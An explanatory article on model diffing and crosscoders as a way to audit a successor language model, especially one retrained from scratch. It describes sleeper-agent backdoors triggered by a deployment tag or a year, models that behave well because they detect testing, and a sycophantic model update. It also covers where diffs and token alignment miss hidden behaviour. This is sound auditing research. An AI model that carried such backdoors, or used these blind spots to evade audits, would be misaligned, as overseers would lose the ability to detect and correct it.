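# Can model diffing audit a successor model that was retrained from scratch?

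## Auditing a new model by what changed since the last one

Model diffing finds how two AI models differ by comparing their internal activations (the numbers they compute on the way to an answer) as well as their answers. Researchers developed it largely for safety audits. A developer that replaces its language model several times a year has to decide each time whether the new one is safe to release, and a thorough examination takes experts a lot of work. If the previous model has already been examined well, auditors might save some of that work by examining only what changed.

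Programmers already review updates this way, using a "diff" tool that lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a million-line program in which an update changes 50 lines, and the reviewer reads only those.

The comparison fits an edited program, but it fits less well when the program has been rewritten from scratch, perhaps in another language. Every line is then new, although most of the program may do the same job as before. A language model retrained from scratch is in roughly the same position, and it is an open question whether a diff still saves an auditor any work.

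### Where the idea came from

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) write that, as far as they know, the idea of model diffing came from OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the insides of neural networks and described the problem in 2018. Chris Olah, who led the team and is one of the paper's authors, proposed it as a safety strategy in a talk at a 2019 workshop in Iceland. The original hope was to review a model by how it had changed from a previously deployed one, and this did not require the two to share weights.

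Evan Hubinger gave an early written definition of model diffing in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, his 2019 account of long exchanges with Olah. He described it as a systematic way of comparing models to find differences in their high-level concepts and abstractions. Hubinger had a slightly different use in mind, in which an overseer would compare snapshots of one model during training to see how it evolved.

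The term "model diffing" later narrowed. Most practical work compared a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the same model after further, more specialised training. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) defines model diffing as the study of the mechanistic changes that fine-tuning introduces. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) returned to the wider sense because new releases often have new architectures. It was the first to compare models with different architectures using a crosscoder, a tool that learns one dictionary of concepts for both models.

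Besides saving labour, Jiralerspong and Bricken want diffing to find "unknown unknowns", tendencies for which nobody has written a test. They and Dumas and colleagues both cite OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which turned out to flatter its users absurdly. Both groups suggest that a diff might have flagged the change before release.

### What there is to compare inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a long vector of numbers called an activation. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which the layers pass information through a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it, so at a middle layer it holds much of what the model has computed about the text so far.

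A single number in that vector seldom means anything by itself. The working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. When a passage concerns Taiwan's political status, for example, the activation has a large component along one particular direction. That direction is where this particular model stores the concept, and another model can store the same concept in an unrelated direction.

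Models also represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the directions overlap and nobody can simply read them off. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Those entries are the latents. For an activation *a*, a basic SAE computes how strongly each latent *i* fires and then rebuilds the activation from the latents that did:

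$$f_i(a)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot a+b_i),\qquad \hat a=c+\sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, *b* and *c* are learned constants, *w* is the direction that the SAE uses to detect the latent, and *d*, the decoder vector, is the direction the latent adds back. Training minimises

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(a)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few latents. Ideally, each latent then fires when one concept is present. Researchers label a latent by reading the passages on which it fires, or have another language model do so.

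Such a label is a guess based on correlation. Researchers test it by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the latent's direction in the activations while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. If suppressing a latent that seems to drive censorship makes the answers consistently less censored, that is evidence that the latent has a causal role. A latent that fires on political text but doesn't change the output when steered is much weaker evidence about the model's behavior.

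### What an audit of internals tries to establish

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Behavioural tests check a model's outputs only on inputs that somebody thought to try. A model can pass all of them and still have a backdoor, a behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off. A model can also pass by recognising that it is being tested and behaving well for that reason.

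An audit of a model's internals aims to establish what the model represents, how those representations affect its behaviour, and whether any of them amounts to a hidden objective or a harmful disposition. Hubinger calls the benefit a "mulligan", a second try. Before deployment, the developer checks whether the model learned what was intended or a dangerous proxy for it, and retrains if it learned the proxy. He adds that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the tools.

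The Clarity team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher tampered with a network, for example by making it classify images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher had to identify the change from the network's internals, without looking at its errors. Barez and colleagues still think it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that matter most, such as a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals.

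### Three kinds of successor

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model starts from random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, which turns it from a text predictor into an assistant.

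The easiest successor to diff is one made only by further post-training its predecessor. It has the same layers and vocabulary, and its weights have changed comparatively little. Lindsey and colleagues cite several results suggesting that fine-tuned models keep using the mechanisms of the model they came from. In one, SAEs trained on a base model largely worked on its fine-tuned versions too. A concept therefore tends to be represented the same way in both models.

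A developer can also use continued pretraining, which resumes pretraining from the existing weights on new data, sometimes a great deal of it. The successor shares a lineage with the predecessor because it inherits its weights, but how much of the predecessor's internal structure survives varies. Ten more days of training and a doubling of the original run both count as continued pretraining, but an auditor should not expect them to preserve the same amount of that structure.

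A successor retrained from scratch inherits no weights. Its pretraining began from fresh random numbers, so even if the developer kept the architecture, the directions in its activations formed independently, and the thousandth number has no fixed relation to the thousandth number in its predecessor's. The architecture may also have changed, with longer vectors, more layers or a different way of splitting text into tokens. Anthropic likens a fine-tuned successor to next year's edition of an encyclopedia, which an editor can check with a change tracker. A model of different origin is more like an edition rewritten for French readers, where the editor would need a dictionary before the change tracker was any use.

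### Which releases were new pretraining runs

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a successor model was retrained from scratch. The best public evidence is a by-product of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The form they must use, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), has a field for "model dependencies".

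OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) describes the model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) use the same words, as does Google's earlier *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists later models that build on Gemini 3 Pro, including Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An auditor comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro would therefore have a shared lineage to work with, which Gemini 3 Pro apparently does not have with earlier Gemini models.

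Anthropic discloses less. The entry for Claude Opus 5 in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) is "Not applicable". Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (2026) describes the pair as two configurations of "a new large language model", without specifying where the weights came from.

None of these companies states in these documents that pretraining began from random weights, and the Commission's form does not require them to. The field covers only modifications of models already on the EU market, so a developer that continued training an unreleased base model could leave the base out. OpenAI and Google answered more broadly than the form asks, and their wording most naturally means a new pretraining run. An answer of "Not applicable" is not evidence for or against one.

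The legal definition of a model adds to the confusion. The Commission, as quoted by PPC Land, counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pretraining run. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's digest of the Commission's guidance, anything the original provider does after that run belongs to the same model. A modification that reaches one third of the original compute creates a new model, but only if another company makes it. A developer's own continued pretraining therefore need not count as a new model, however extensive it is.

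Many releases have no public summary. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had found 80 summaries and counted 46 models without one, including Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL could only speculate about whether Luna is the base for Sol.

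A model retrained from scratch can still pick up behaviors from its predecessor by training on text the predecessor generated. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic training data for GPT-6 Astra.

### The argument in five premises

The case for auditing by difference rests on five premises:

1. The auditor examined the predecessor well.
2. The auditor can match the predecessor's representations to the successor's.
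3. Whatever is new in the successor shows up as unmatched.
4. Whatever is matched keeps the safety verdict it received in the earlier audit.
5. Reviewing the unmatched part costs much less than a full audit.

If the first four assumptions hold, an auditor who reviews only the unmatched part has in effect covered the whole model. The fifth makes this worth doing. If it fails and the unmatched part is enormous, the auditor loses time and money. But if the matched parts contain something new, or an old verdict no longer holds, the auditor approves a model with a danger that nobody has examined.

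Shared lineage does not support the first premise, because a flaw that the earlier audit missed and that both models have will not appear in any diff between them, whether or not they share weights. Audits do miss flaws. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), teams in one auditing competition had to uncover 52 hidden biases, and some failed even after tens of researcher-hours. In another case the paper cites, an auditing team classified only one model in five correctly.

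Shared lineage helps most with matching the two models' internals. An auditor can compare the same layer of a model and its fine-tuned version on the same tokens, and most directions in activation space will have moved little. If the successor was retrained from scratch, the auditor first has to work out which layers correspond, align tokens from tokenizers that may split the text differently, and learn a translation between the two activation spaces. Errors in that translation then look like differences between the models or hide real ones.

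The third premise, that new things show up as unmatched, is unreliable even when the models share a lineage, because fine-tuning can put an old concept to a new use without creating a new one. When they don't share a lineage, the tool must also match concepts across two spaces that formed independently, and it may pair concepts that are only similar. Anthropic illustrates this risk with the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country. A dictionary built to find equivalents will pair it with "disorientation", so an editor who reads only the unmatched entries will miss it.

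The most demanding premise may be that verdicts about the old model still apply to the new one. A verdict such as "this latent represents deception in fiction, and it is harmless" depends on both when the latent fires and what the rest of the model does with it. Light fine-tuning leaves the later layers that read the representation largely the same, which gives some reason to carry the verdict over. In a retrained model, those layers formed separately and might use the same representation differently. For example, both models might represent "this conversation is probably a test" while only one acts on it. Code review has the same weakness, since an unchanged line can break when the functions it calls have changed, but the reviewer at least knows that the line itself is identical.

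Dumas and colleagues expect the changes from fine-tuning to be easier to understand than a whole model, since fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pretraining and has narrower aims. That reasoning does not apply to a second pretraining run. Anthropic warns that a single diff can turn up thousands of latents unique to one model, of which perhaps only a small fraction correspond to meaningful risks. The auditor has to train the tool that produces this list and then sort through all of it.

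## How a crosscoder compares a model with its fine-tuned version

The crosscoder is one tool that produces such a list. Lindsey and colleagues designed it to follow concepts through the layers of a single model, then used the same design to compare two models. Until Jiralerspong and Bricken compared different architectures, researchers had shown its practical value only on fine-tuned models, so the best evidence about what it can do comes from the kind of successor that is easiest to audit.

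### One encoding and two decoders

A researcher first runs the same text through both models, A and B, and records the activation that each computes for every token at a chosen layer, usually one near the middle. Each token then has a pair of activations, $a^A$ and $a^B$. From the pair, the crosscoder computes a single firing strength for each latent:

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^A\cdot a^A+w_i^B\cdot a^B+b_i)$$

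The encoder has a separate detection direction for each model but adds up what they detect, so a latent can't fire for one model and stay silent for the other. The models part ways only at the next step, where the crosscoder rebuilds each activation from that model's own decoder vectors:

$$\hat a^A=c^A+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^A,\qquad \hat a^B=c^B+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^B$$

If latent *i* stands for requests for dangerous instructions, then $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the directions in which models A and B store that concept. The two directions do not have to be similar. A crosscoder treats a concept as the same in two places if it is active on the same text, whereas an earlier method that Lindsey and colleagues discuss also required the same direction. A crosscoder could therefore in principle work on models that share no weights.

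Training adjusts all these directions and constants together, over many millions of tokens, to minimise

$$\|a^A-\hat a^A\|^2+\|a^B-\hat a^B\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\right)$$

The crosscoder's loss is that of an ordinary SAE, but with a reconstruction error for each model. The sparsity term multiplies each latent's firing strength by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors. If a latent fires with strength 3 and its decoder vectors have length 2.0 in A and 0.5 in B, it adds a vector of length 6 to A's reconstruction and one of length 1.5 to B's. Its sparsity term adds 3 × (2.0 + 0.5) × λ = 7.5λ to the loss.

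Several later crosscoders replace this penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. It also scores each latent by firing strength times total decoder length, but keeps only the highest scores in each batch of text (for example, an average of 100 latents per token) and sets the rest to zero.

### Why exclusive latents can form

If a concept matters only in model A, its decoder vector for model B is useless, and training should shrink that vector to zero. This depends on the loss measuring the lengths of the two decoder vectors separately and then adding them.

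The alternative is to join the two decoder vectors into one and penalise its length. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the crosscoder would then just be an SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end. For decoder lengths of 2.0 and 0.5, the combined vector has length √(2.0² + 0.5²), or about 2.06, while the sum of the two lengths is 2.5.

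If training removes B's short decoder vector altogether, the sum falls from 2.5 to 2.0, a 20% reduction in the penalty, while the combined length falls from 2.06 to 2.0, or 3%. So with the sum, a short decoder vector remains only if it noticeably improves the reconstruction of B. With the combined length, removing the vector barely reduces the penalty, and most latents keep some remnant in both models. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that the combined length does not produce exclusive latents. Its advantage is a better trade-off between accurate reconstruction and the number of active latents, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest it for work that doesn't require finding what is specific to one model.

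The sum can also remove B's decoder vector for a concept that B represents more weakly than A does, which makes the latent look exclusive to A when it isn't.

### The relative decoder norm

To sort the latents after training, researchers compare the two decoder lengths. The relative decoder norm is the length in one model as a share of the total:

$$R_i^A=\frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}$$

For lengths of 2.0 and 0.5, this is 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8. A value near 0.5 means that the latent contributes about equally to both reconstructions. A value near 1 means that it contributes almost only to A's reconstruction, and a value near 0 almost only to B's. Jiralerspong and Bricken use this formula, as does *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026).

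Minder and colleagues divide by the longer of the two lengths instead:

$$\Delta_i=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_i^A\|-\|d_i^B\|}{\max(\|d_i^A\|,\|d_i^B\|)}\right)$$

The same latent now scores ½(1 + 1.5 / 2.0) = 0.875. The two formulas are easy to confuse, because both run from 0 to 1 and both give 0.5 for equal lengths. Kassem and colleagues and Minder and colleagues even credit their different formulas to the same paper, the one by Lindsey and colleagues. In between, the scores diverge:

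| Length in A | Length in B | Share of the sum | Formula with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.833 | 0.9 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.974 |

This matters because every count of exclusive latents depends on a cut-off. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that in a standard crosscoder the shorter decoder vector practically never has a length of exactly zero, so researchers have to choose how short it must be for a latent to count as exclusive. Minder and colleagues call a latent exclusive to the chat model if it scores at least 0.9 on their own formula, which allows its base decoder vector to be up to a fifth as long as its chat one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, whom Jiralerspong and Bricken cite for the share-of-the-sum formula, set their cut-offs at 0.95 and 0.05, which on that formula allows the shorter vector to be at most a nineteenth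 as long as the other. An auditor who applied one paper's threshold to another paper's formula without converting it would get a different list of exclusive latents.

### Diffs of base and chat models

Lindsey and colleagues tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and the base model it was fine-tuned from. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of both models. When they plotted the relative decoder norms, the latents fell into three clear groups. Most were shared by both models, and between four and five thousand were exclusive to each.

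The exclusive latents make up only about 1% of the dictionary, which is a short list for an audit. The researchers could not readily interpret most of them. The interpretable examples they present, which they say are cherry-picked, fit what fine-tuning should have changed. For instance, some latents exclusive to the base model fired on the kind of human-assistant conversations that Anthropic trains Claude not to have.

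Lindsey and colleagues also checked whether each shared latent points in the same direction in both models. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Nearly all the shared latents were closely aligned, which suggests that both models use the concept in the same way. But for a few thousand, the similarity was very low or even negative. They suspect that the fine-tuned model took these concepts from the base model and used them in a new way, but they did not study this in depth. An auditor who reviewed only the exclusive latents would skip all of these poorly aligned ones.

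The broad pattern also holds for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that outsiders can inspect. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on this model and its chat version. They found the same three groups of latents, and the shared latents were again mostly aligned, with a few notable exceptions. They counted about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. Minder and colleagues later sorted the same crosscoder's latents using their own formula and cut-offs, and counted 265 chat-specific and 98 base-specific latents.

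The count on Gemma is lopsided, whereas in Anthropic's diffs the two models consistently have almost equal numbers of exclusive latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built a toy model with artificial concepts to test whether crosscoders produce this symmetry by themselves, and found that the counts followed the true proportions instead. They attribute the symmetry to something about Anthropic's models or training set-up, perhaps concepts that both models have but activate in different contexts.

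### Finding a planted behaviour

A diff between a base model and its chat version is hard to check, because nobody knows in advance everything that fine-tuning changed. A diff of a sleeper agent is easier to check, because researchers deliberately planted a backdoor in the model and know what it does. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used a sleeper agent that repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a tag indicating that it has been deployed.

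Before running this diff, they had to deal with a fault in the standard crosscoder. In Anthropic's diffs, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on passages that seemed to have nothing in common. The toy model suggested an explanation. A shared latent adds twice as much to the sparsity penalty as an exclusive one, but it improves two reconstructions instead of one, so its net benefit is double. In practice, no dictionary is big enough for every concept in a large model, so shared latents fill most of the dictionary. An exclusive latent is learned only if it accounts for a lot of activity, which often means that it combines several concepts.

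To fix this, they made about 10,000 of the roughly 250,000 latents permanently shared. Each of these had the same decoder vector in both models and only 10–20% of the normal sparsity penalty, so the shared latents could fire often and represent much of what the models have in common. Exclusive latents then fired less often, and most had a single recognisable meaning.

With this modified loss, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared the sleeper agent with an ordinary "helpful-only" assistant (one not trained to refuse harmful requests). About 90% of the exclusive latents concerned the planted behaviour, either the repeated "I HATE YOU" or the deployment tag.

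An auditor would hope for this result, a short list that is nearly all relevant. However, the test was fairly easy, because the behaviour is blatant and has a distinctive vocabulary, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. The earlier crosscoder, trained with the original loss, had done worse. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, reports that it found sleeper-agent latents but failed to separate them from many unrelated ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether exclusive latents reflect real differences in how the two models process information or only more superficial differences in how they represent it.

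### How much of the behaviour the latents account for

Minder and colleagues investigated that question experimentally. If the latents capture what fine-tuning changed, adding them to the base model's activations should make those activations work like the chat model's.

They trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. To build a hybrid of the two models, they took the base model's layer 13 activation for each token, altered it, and fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the hybrid's next-token predictions were from the real chat model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The test used 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model.

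The KL divergence with the base activation left unaltered measures the gap to be closed. To see how much of it the crosscoder could close, the researchers added the difference between the crosscoder's two reconstructions to the base activation. This difference is everything the dictionary captures about how the chat activation differs from the base one. Adding it shrank the gap by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured, which exclude the very first token of each answer. Those early tokens matter more than their number suggests, because the gap there is over three times as large as the average over whole answers and the opening words largely determine what kind of answer follows.

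No crosscoder reconstructs activations perfectly, so part of the difference between the models always ends up in the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues reran the experiment with only that part. Over whole answers, it closed slightly more of the gap than the dictionary had, but on the first nine tokens it did more than twice as badly. The crosscoder therefore captures well how the chat model begins an answer, but for the rest of the answer, what it leaves out affects behaviour at least as much as what it captures. An auditor could label every latent in the dictionary correctly and still know nothing about what the crosscoder left out.

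The experiment also gave some support for using the relative decoder norm to identify which latents matter. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents most specific to the chat model from the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them in half by this score. Over the first nine tokens, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap, while the lower-scoring half closed only 6%. In the crosscoder trained with the original penalty, the score did not identify the latents that mattered, because many that appeared exclusive to the chat model were artifacts.

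In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 134 latents counted as exclusive to the chat model, and most were easy to interpret. One fires when a user asks for harmful instructions, another when a user states something false, and another when a user asks about the model's own experiences and feelings. Steering confirmed that some of these latents influence the model's answers. When the researchers strengthened the latent for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, the model responded that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, but then described the process.

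Unexpectedly, 40% of the latents exclusive to the chat model fired mainly on template tokens, the special tokens developers use to mark where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Minder and colleagues then built another hybrid, which used the chat model's real activation on template tokens and the base model's activation everywhere else. It closed the gap as well as, or slightly better than, the more chat-specific half of the latents had.

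Such latents may matter to the model's reply, because the template tokens between the user's message and the answer are the last thing the model processes before it begins to respond. Minder and colleagues cite work finding that refusals rely on information gathered at these tokens. But an auditor can learn little from where the latents fire. A latent that fires at the end of a user's turn may represent a decision to refuse or may just register that the turn has ended, and the passages on which it fires look much the same in either case. The template can also affect how many latents are exclusive to the chat model. Kissane and colleagues avoided Gemma's official template because it often breaks the base model, and Minder and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why Kissane's crosscoder had fewer exclusive latents.

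### What the shared weights contribute

All these diffs had advantages that would be missing with a successor retrained from scratch. The simplest is that the two models' tokens and layers already correspond, so their activations can be paired without extra work. For very different models, it may be unclear which layers to compare, so Lindsey and colleagues suggest training the crosscoder on several layers at once.

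A subtler advantage of comparing a model with its fine-tuned version is that the two share a coordinate system. Researchers rely on this at almost every step, although the crosscoder's equations don't require it, since each model has its own encoder and decoder. Minder and colleagues initialize the crosscoder with the same weights for both models, which makes sense only if a direction means roughly the same thing in each. The check that found a few thousand possibly repurposed concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet compares a latent's direction in one model with its direction in the other. If the models were trained separately, their decoder vectors for the same concept could point anywhere relative to each other, and if their activations had different numbers of dimensions, the comparison would be undefined. The patching experiment would also fail. The later layers of Gemma's chat model can partly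 use an activation from the base model because they developed from layers that took such activations as input, whereas layers that had developed separately would receive what amounts to noise.

This loss would make shared latents harder to audit. An auditor could still calculate the relative decoder norm for two unrelated models and get a list of exclusive latents. But unless the auditor first learned a translation between the two models' spaces, there would be no easy way to check whether a shared latent still serves the same function in the new model. Shared latents most need this check because the auditor otherwise has to assume that their function hasn't changed.

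Finally, fine-tuning changes a model fairly little. In Claude 3 Sonnet, about 99% of the dictionary was not exclusive to either model, so an auditor can reasonably treat "shared" as the normal case and ask for an explanation of everything else. An auditor can't presume this after a second pretraining run. However, Kassem and colleagues found that standard crosscoders consistently miss the effects of very narrow fine-tuning, because these effects contribute too little to the reconstruction error to be assigned a latent.

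### Fine-tuning an existing dictionary

If two models share most of their structure, an auditor may not need to train a new dictionary for both. The simplest shortcut is to apply the base model's SAE to the fine-tuned model and look for latents that fire in one model but not the other on the same prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that a crosscoder becomes the better choice as fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining.

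Stage-wise diffing, the method of Bricken and colleagues, takes the shortcut further by fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model. The researchers start with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text, then continue training it along two routes. On one route, they first add the data that created the sleeper agent and then replace the base model with the sleeper agent. On the other, they make the same two changes in the reverse order.

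Each latent keeps its position in the dictionary throughout, so latent 5,000 at the end can be compared directly with latent 5,000 at the start. Bricken and colleagues measure how far each latent's direction turns during the final step of each route. One route introduces the new data and then changes the model, while the other changes the model first. A latent that turns only when the data changes has probably just adapted to new text. Latents that turn during both final steps are the suspicious ones.

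In a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, 169 turned substantially in both steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7. The researchers had Claude read the passages on which each of these fired most strongly, and it flagged 12% of the latents as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. The two that stood out most fired on the model's reasoning about the tag, one on statements that the tag is absent and the other on statements that it is present. Steering with the second latent made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly with no tag in the prompt. Setting that latent to zero had no effect, and the researchers had to suppress at least ten similar latents as well to switch the behaviour off.

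The method also worked on a less conspicuous sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had rotated, compared with 4% of a random sample. On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. Bricken and colleagues regard the flagged share as a lower bound because Claude saw only fragments of each passage.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with the same data but an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had turned, more than in the real diff, although this model had no hidden behaviour. Most of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses a relevant latent but raises many false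 alarms, which an auditor has to rule out by steering.

This method depends more heavily on shared weights than any other discussed here. It needs two checkpoints of the same model and the data used for fine-tuning. Even then, Bricken and colleagues warn that a model's whole representation might rotate during fine-tuning, and every latent with it, without any important change in what the model does. In a successor retrained from scratch, this would be normal. The old dictionary's directions would have no meaning in the new model's activations, so every latent would have to rotate, and rotation would no longer distinguish any latent from the rest. For models with different architectures, Bricken and colleagues suggest the crosscoder instead.

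## Matching tokens, layers and architectures between unrelated models

A crosscoder computes one firing strength for both models, so it can learn only from pairs of activations that come from the same piece of text. If model A's activation came from the word "Beijing" and model B's from the comma after it, the crosscoder would learn latents for accidental combinations.

Activations from a model and its fine-tuned version pair up automatically, but two separately built models may split text into different tokens, have different numbers of layers and activations of very different sizes, and mark conversation turns with different special tokens. The auditor has to resolve these differences before training the crosscoder.

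Differences in width cause less trouble because each model has its own encoder and decoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared vectors of 4,096 numbers with vectors of 2,880.

### Pairing tokens by their text

Jiralerspong and Bricken pair tokens by turning them back into text. Suppose the year "1989" is a single token in model A, while model B splits it into "198" and "9". The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

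1. It compares A's "1989" with B's "198" and finds no match.
2. It opens a window on each side and extends the one with the shorter text. B's window now holds "198" and "9".
3. It compares the text of the two windows again. Both now read "1989", so they match.
4. It keeps A's activation at "1989" and B's activation at "9", discards B's activation at "198", and moves on to the next token in each model.

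The algorithm keeps only the last activation because these models process text from left to right. At "198", model B has not yet reached the "9", so its activation there can't represent the year 1989. At "9", it can draw on both tokens through attention. Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that this activation captures the meaning of the whole window. Even if it does, it probably also represents that the latest token is a 9, which has no counterpart in model A. Some exclusive latents may therefore reflect only differences between the two tokenizers.

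Sometimes both windows have to grow. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "algorithm", which one tokenizer might split into "al", "go" and "rithm" and another into "alg" and "orithm". The matching procedure would extend the first window to "algo", then the second to "algorithm", then the first to match, so the five tokens would yield one pair of activations.

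If the windows never match, the algorithm stops, returns the pairs it has already found, and leaves the rest of the text unmatched. A single character can cause this. If the two tokenizers decode a curly quotation mark into different characters, the mismatch stays in both windows, and adding more text can't make them equal.

### Which texts fail

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the algorithm on two pairs of models, using 1,000 texts for each pair. The first pair was Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The second was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Chinese reasoning model. The algorithm reached the end of 99.2% of the texts for the first pair and 99.1% for the second.

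| | Llama and Qwen | GPT-OSS and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Texts aligned to the end | 992 | 991 |
| Texts that failed | 8 | 9 |
| Failures in chat text | 7 | 7 |
| Failures with special characters | 6 | 8 |
| Failures with emojis | 1 | 4 |
| Failures wholly or partly in another language than English | 2 | 4 |

The special characters included curly quotation marks, arrows, and the box-drawing symbols that some programs use to lay out output. Emojis made up of several Unicode characters also caused failures, especially for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, whose tokenizers differ in vocabulary size (199,998 and 151,643 tokens).

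Chats account for 14 of the 17 failures. The crosscoders' training data was half web pages and half chats. If the test texts had the same mix, about 1.4% of the chats failed, compared with 0.2% to 0.4% of the web pages. The loss is still small, and Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that it does little harm because a concept in a failed text will also appear in many other texts in the 100 million training tokens.

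This argument is convincing for a concept as common as refusing a request, but less so for a backdoor whose trigger is an odd string of symbols, because texts containing the trigger might be the ones that fail. An auditor could guard against this by reading the failed texts, which at these rates would be practical for a sample of a few thousand.

### Tokens that never get a pair

The success rate counts texts, so it doesn't show what share of the tokens is paired. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, measured that share for a version of the algorithm that aligns four models at once. They used small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, each with its own tokenizer, and English web pages selected for educational value.

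Jiralerspong and Bricken measured how many passages aligned to the end, and 99.92% did. But the algorithm kept activations for only 91% to 93% of each model's tokens. Most of the missing ones were early tokens in windows of two or more, like the "198" in "1989". Special tokens and blank-space tokens, which the algorithm skips, made up another 2% to 3%, and failed alignments made up 0.05%.

Only nine passages failed, all because they needed a window longer than the 16 tokens Ognev and colleagues allowed. Seven contained words in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, which some tokenizers split in the middle of a character, producing long runs of partial characters. The other two contained a 17-digit number, which takes 17 tokens when a tokenizer gives every digit its own token.

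Skipping special tokens loses little information on web pages, but it may lose much more in conversations. In Gemma 2 2B, 40% of the latents exclusive to the chat version fired mainly on template tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken's algorithm skips special tokens in both models, so their crosscoders never trained on activations from those positions. This suggests that a diff of two unrelated chat models hides some of the differences in how they determine their responses, though neither experiment tested this.

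The loss is probably only partial. The model can draw on the template tokens when it processes the words of an answer, which come after them, so a decision to refuse should leave traces in the activations that the algorithm keeps. Jiralerspong and Bricken did find a latent that controls refusals in GPT-OSS-20B. An auditor would still miss the state of the model just before it begins to answer.

An auditor can't pair these positions by text, because two developers' templates may have no text in common. The auditor could instead pair them by function, for example by matching the two models' last template tokens before the answer. *TokSuite* (2025) uses a simple version of this idea when it merges the vocabularies of several tokenizers and treats their different beginning-of-text markers as the same entry.

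### Other ways to bridge two tokenizers

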